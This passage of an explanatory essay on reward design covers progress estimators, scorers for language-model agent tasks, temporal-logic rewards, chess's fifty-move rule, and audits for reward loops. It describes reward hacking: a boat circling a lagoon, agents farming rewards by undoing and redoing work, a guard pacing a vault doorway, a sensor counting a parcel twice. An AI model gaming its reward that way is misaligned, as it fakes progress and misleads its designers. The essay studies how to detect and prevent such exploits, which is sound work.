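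Judgements differ even with the instructions. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators independently labelled 8,146 of the recordings and agreed on the main type of event in 87.56 percent of them.

Nie and colleagues then trained a model to estimate progress from video and used its estimates as the potential for shaping rewards. Across 40 simulated tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 18 percentage points more often on average than robots rewarded only for finishing. Adapting the model to a new task on a real robot required about a minute of human annotation. A little human judgement can therefore be very useful, but the model reproduces it imperfectly. In a smaller experiment, they checked recordings in which a robot lost progress and never regained it. The model's estimates correctly fell in 54 percent of the comparisons, compared with 42 percent for a model trained on time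 alone. A net-change test that used these estimates as its variable would often miss such losses.

### Scorers built for one task

When the work consists of computer files, a program can measure progress if it has the right answer. In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) built 1,170 practice tasks for language-model agents on this principle. For each task, a program generates a complete and correct set of data, such as the records of a retail warehouse. It then damages a copy, for example by adding duplicate records, and keeps track of the changes. The agent sees only the damaged copy and has to produce correct output from it.

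The scorer divides the work into parts and compares each part of the agent's output with the hidden correct version. Progress is a weighted sum,

Φ(s) = w₁c₁(s) + w₂c₂(s) + w₃c₃(s) + …,

where each c is a score between 0 and 1 for one part, and the weights w add up to 1. Some parts depend on others, like the subgoals in *ViStep-RL*, and no part can score higher than any part it depends on. A correct summary table based on wrong sales figures therefore earns nothing.

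The agent's reward at each step is proportional to the change in Φ, and it gets an additional reward of 1 if it submits work that passes a strict final check. The changes cancel over a run, so the total is

1 if the work passes, plus 0.25 × Φ(s_T),

where s_T is the final state of the files. The agent gains nothing by breaking a table and repairing it.

Coding agents wrote the programs that generate the tasks, and Hu and colleagues reviewed them, but somebody had to decide what counts as correct. In one task, the agent reconstructs a company's accounts from filings that report the same cash balance five times with four different values. The right answer is 246 million dollars, because a policy document supplied with the task ranks a structured data feed above the company's amended report, which gives 243. That policy determines whether replacing 243 with 246 is progress. In this case, a careful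 accountant could have confirmed the policy's answer, since only 246 matches the closing balance in the cash-flow statement. Somebody also has to choose the weights, because the data don't determine how much a finished summary is worth compared with a finished sales table.

### Tasks written in logic

A designer can also state the task in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "next", "until" and "eventually". *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. The paper's method converts the formula into a diagram of stages and gives each stage a distance from completion. The distance is 2 at the start, 1 with one flag and 0 with both. If the robot touches the yellow flag, it can no longer complete the task and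 the distance is 15.

The robot earns a reward when the distance falls, but only for steps after which it cannot go back to the earlier stage, so no cycle of stages can earn anything. This prevents farming but doesn't guarantee that the best policy finishes the job. With a discount rate of 0.9, a robot that collects one flag after 10 steps and never reaches the other has a return of 0.39, while a robot that collects the flags after 16 and 20 steps has a return of 0.34. Kwon and colleagues deal with this by changing the distances during training when the robot fails too often.

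The formula contains part of the designer's intent, and the labelling function, which connects the formula to the environment, contains the rest. In Adalat and Belardinelli's method, this function assigns each basic statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 in every state. If the statement is "the floor is clean", someone has to decide how much dust makes it half true.

### The fifty-move rule

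Chess has used a rule of this kind for centuries. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw if each player has made 50 consecutive moves without capturing a piece or moving a pawn. Hashemi (2023), in *The Saving 75-move rule*, explains that the rule is meant to stop players from continuing forever in a position that cannot be won. In effect, the task-relevant variables are the pieces left on the board and the pawns' positions. Captures and pawn moves are good choices because players cannot undo them, so no earlier position can return.

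The rule can deny a win to a player who has a winning position. In the early 20th century, analysts found endgames that a player can win only by making more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. From 1928, FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed extra moves in such cases. It allowed 132 moves for a rook and bishop against a rook, twice the 66 then thought necessary, though the true maximum was later found to be 59. FIDE revised the exceptions several times as computers found more of these endgames, then went back to 50 moves for every position. By 2013, the longest known case needed 545 moves.

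FIDE accepts that the fifty-move rule will sometimes turn a won game into a draw. Hashemi justifies this by saying that a game needs a result within a definite time. Since 2014, the game has also ended automatically after 75 moves without a capture or pawn move, even if neither player claims a draw.

A player can also delay the draw with a pointless pawn move, much as a boat can pass the net-change test by creeping forward. But the 16 pawns can make at most six moves each, and there can be at most 30 captures, so the count can't restart more than 126 times in a game.

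The rule works fairly well because everyone plays the same game and knows in advance what counts. An engineer who wants a similar rule for a new robot has to choose the variables without centuries of games to learn from.

### The test as an audit

The test is still useful because naming the variables that matter can be much easier than writing a good reward. Suppose a task has five features that are each either present or absent. Listing the relevant ones takes five yes-or-no decisions. The features have 32 possible combinations, so setting a separate reward for every pair of starting and ending combinations takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers. A designer would normally use a formula instead, but would still have to decide how to weigh the features against each other, which listing them doesn't require.

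A list of variables is also a useful check on the reward if someone other than the reward's author writes it. If each of them overlooks one exploit in ten, and their oversights are independent, they both miss only one exploit in a hundred, compared with one in ten if they have the same blind spots.

In the annotations that Nie and colleagues collected, a language model caught over 200 of the human annotators' mistakes, although the humans were right more often. A third reviewer examined each of the 1,370 records where the two sets of annotations had conflicts or gaps. Reviewers sided with the human in 1,079 cases and with the language model in 230. They revised both in 47 and could not resolve 14. Among the 6,776 records without a conflict, a check of 800 found only 26 that needed correction.

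Hu and colleagues apply the same principle to software. The program that scores progress, the program that makes the final check and the programs that solve the task must not share code, so that a defect in one doesn't spread to the others. They also reject a task if two separately written solvers produce different answers. The separation is incomplete because all the programs rely on the same hidden correct data, and if those data reflect a misunderstanding of the task, every program may repeat it.

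In an audit, a flag is a reason for a person to look at the loop. If the test flags a patrol, a supervisor can approve it and move on. The approvals then serve the same purpose as the history counter, and the intent enters when the supervisor can watch the behaviour instead of having to imagine it beforehand. This is an advantage because people can recognise problems they did not foresee, as the researchers at OpenAI did when their boat circled in a lagoon.

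The auditor should settle the list of variables before seeing the record. Under exact comparison, adding variables can remove flags but never create them, so a developer who wants a clean report could keep adding details, such as the fuel level, until no flags remain.

### Why not reward the variables directly?

For tasks that end, a designer who can name the right variables is often better off rewarding the agent for changing them than using the test. If the robot has to deliver 100 parcels, the designer can reward it for each parcel that enters the bin, up to 100, so that fumbling earns no reward. Hu and colleagues similarly reward changes in their measure of progress.

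The test remains useful when the auditor can't change the reward, as with the points in a video game, or when nobody knows how much each change should be worth. If the reward and the test use the same variables, the test is no longer an independent check on the reward. For example, if a bin's sensor counts a parcel twice whenever a robot waves it past, the extra count increases a reward based on the sensor and registers as progress in a test based on the same sensor.

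In continuing tasks, changes in an ordinary variable cancel over every round, but a history counter can keep growing. Rewarding changes in the boat's net clockwise motion would favour laps over moving back and forth. This reward is a difference of potentials, but its long-run average isn't always zero because the potential is unbounded.

However, this reward is the Boat Race's hidden performance function. A designer who can build that counter already knows how to write the reward and hardly needs the test, so the objection is mostly right for continuing tasks.

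The exception is a counter that is accurate enough for an audit but too crude to use as a reward. For example, a record of visits to a bank vault would show that a guard never goes there. But a guard rewarded for each visit would soon learn to step in and out of the doorway all night.
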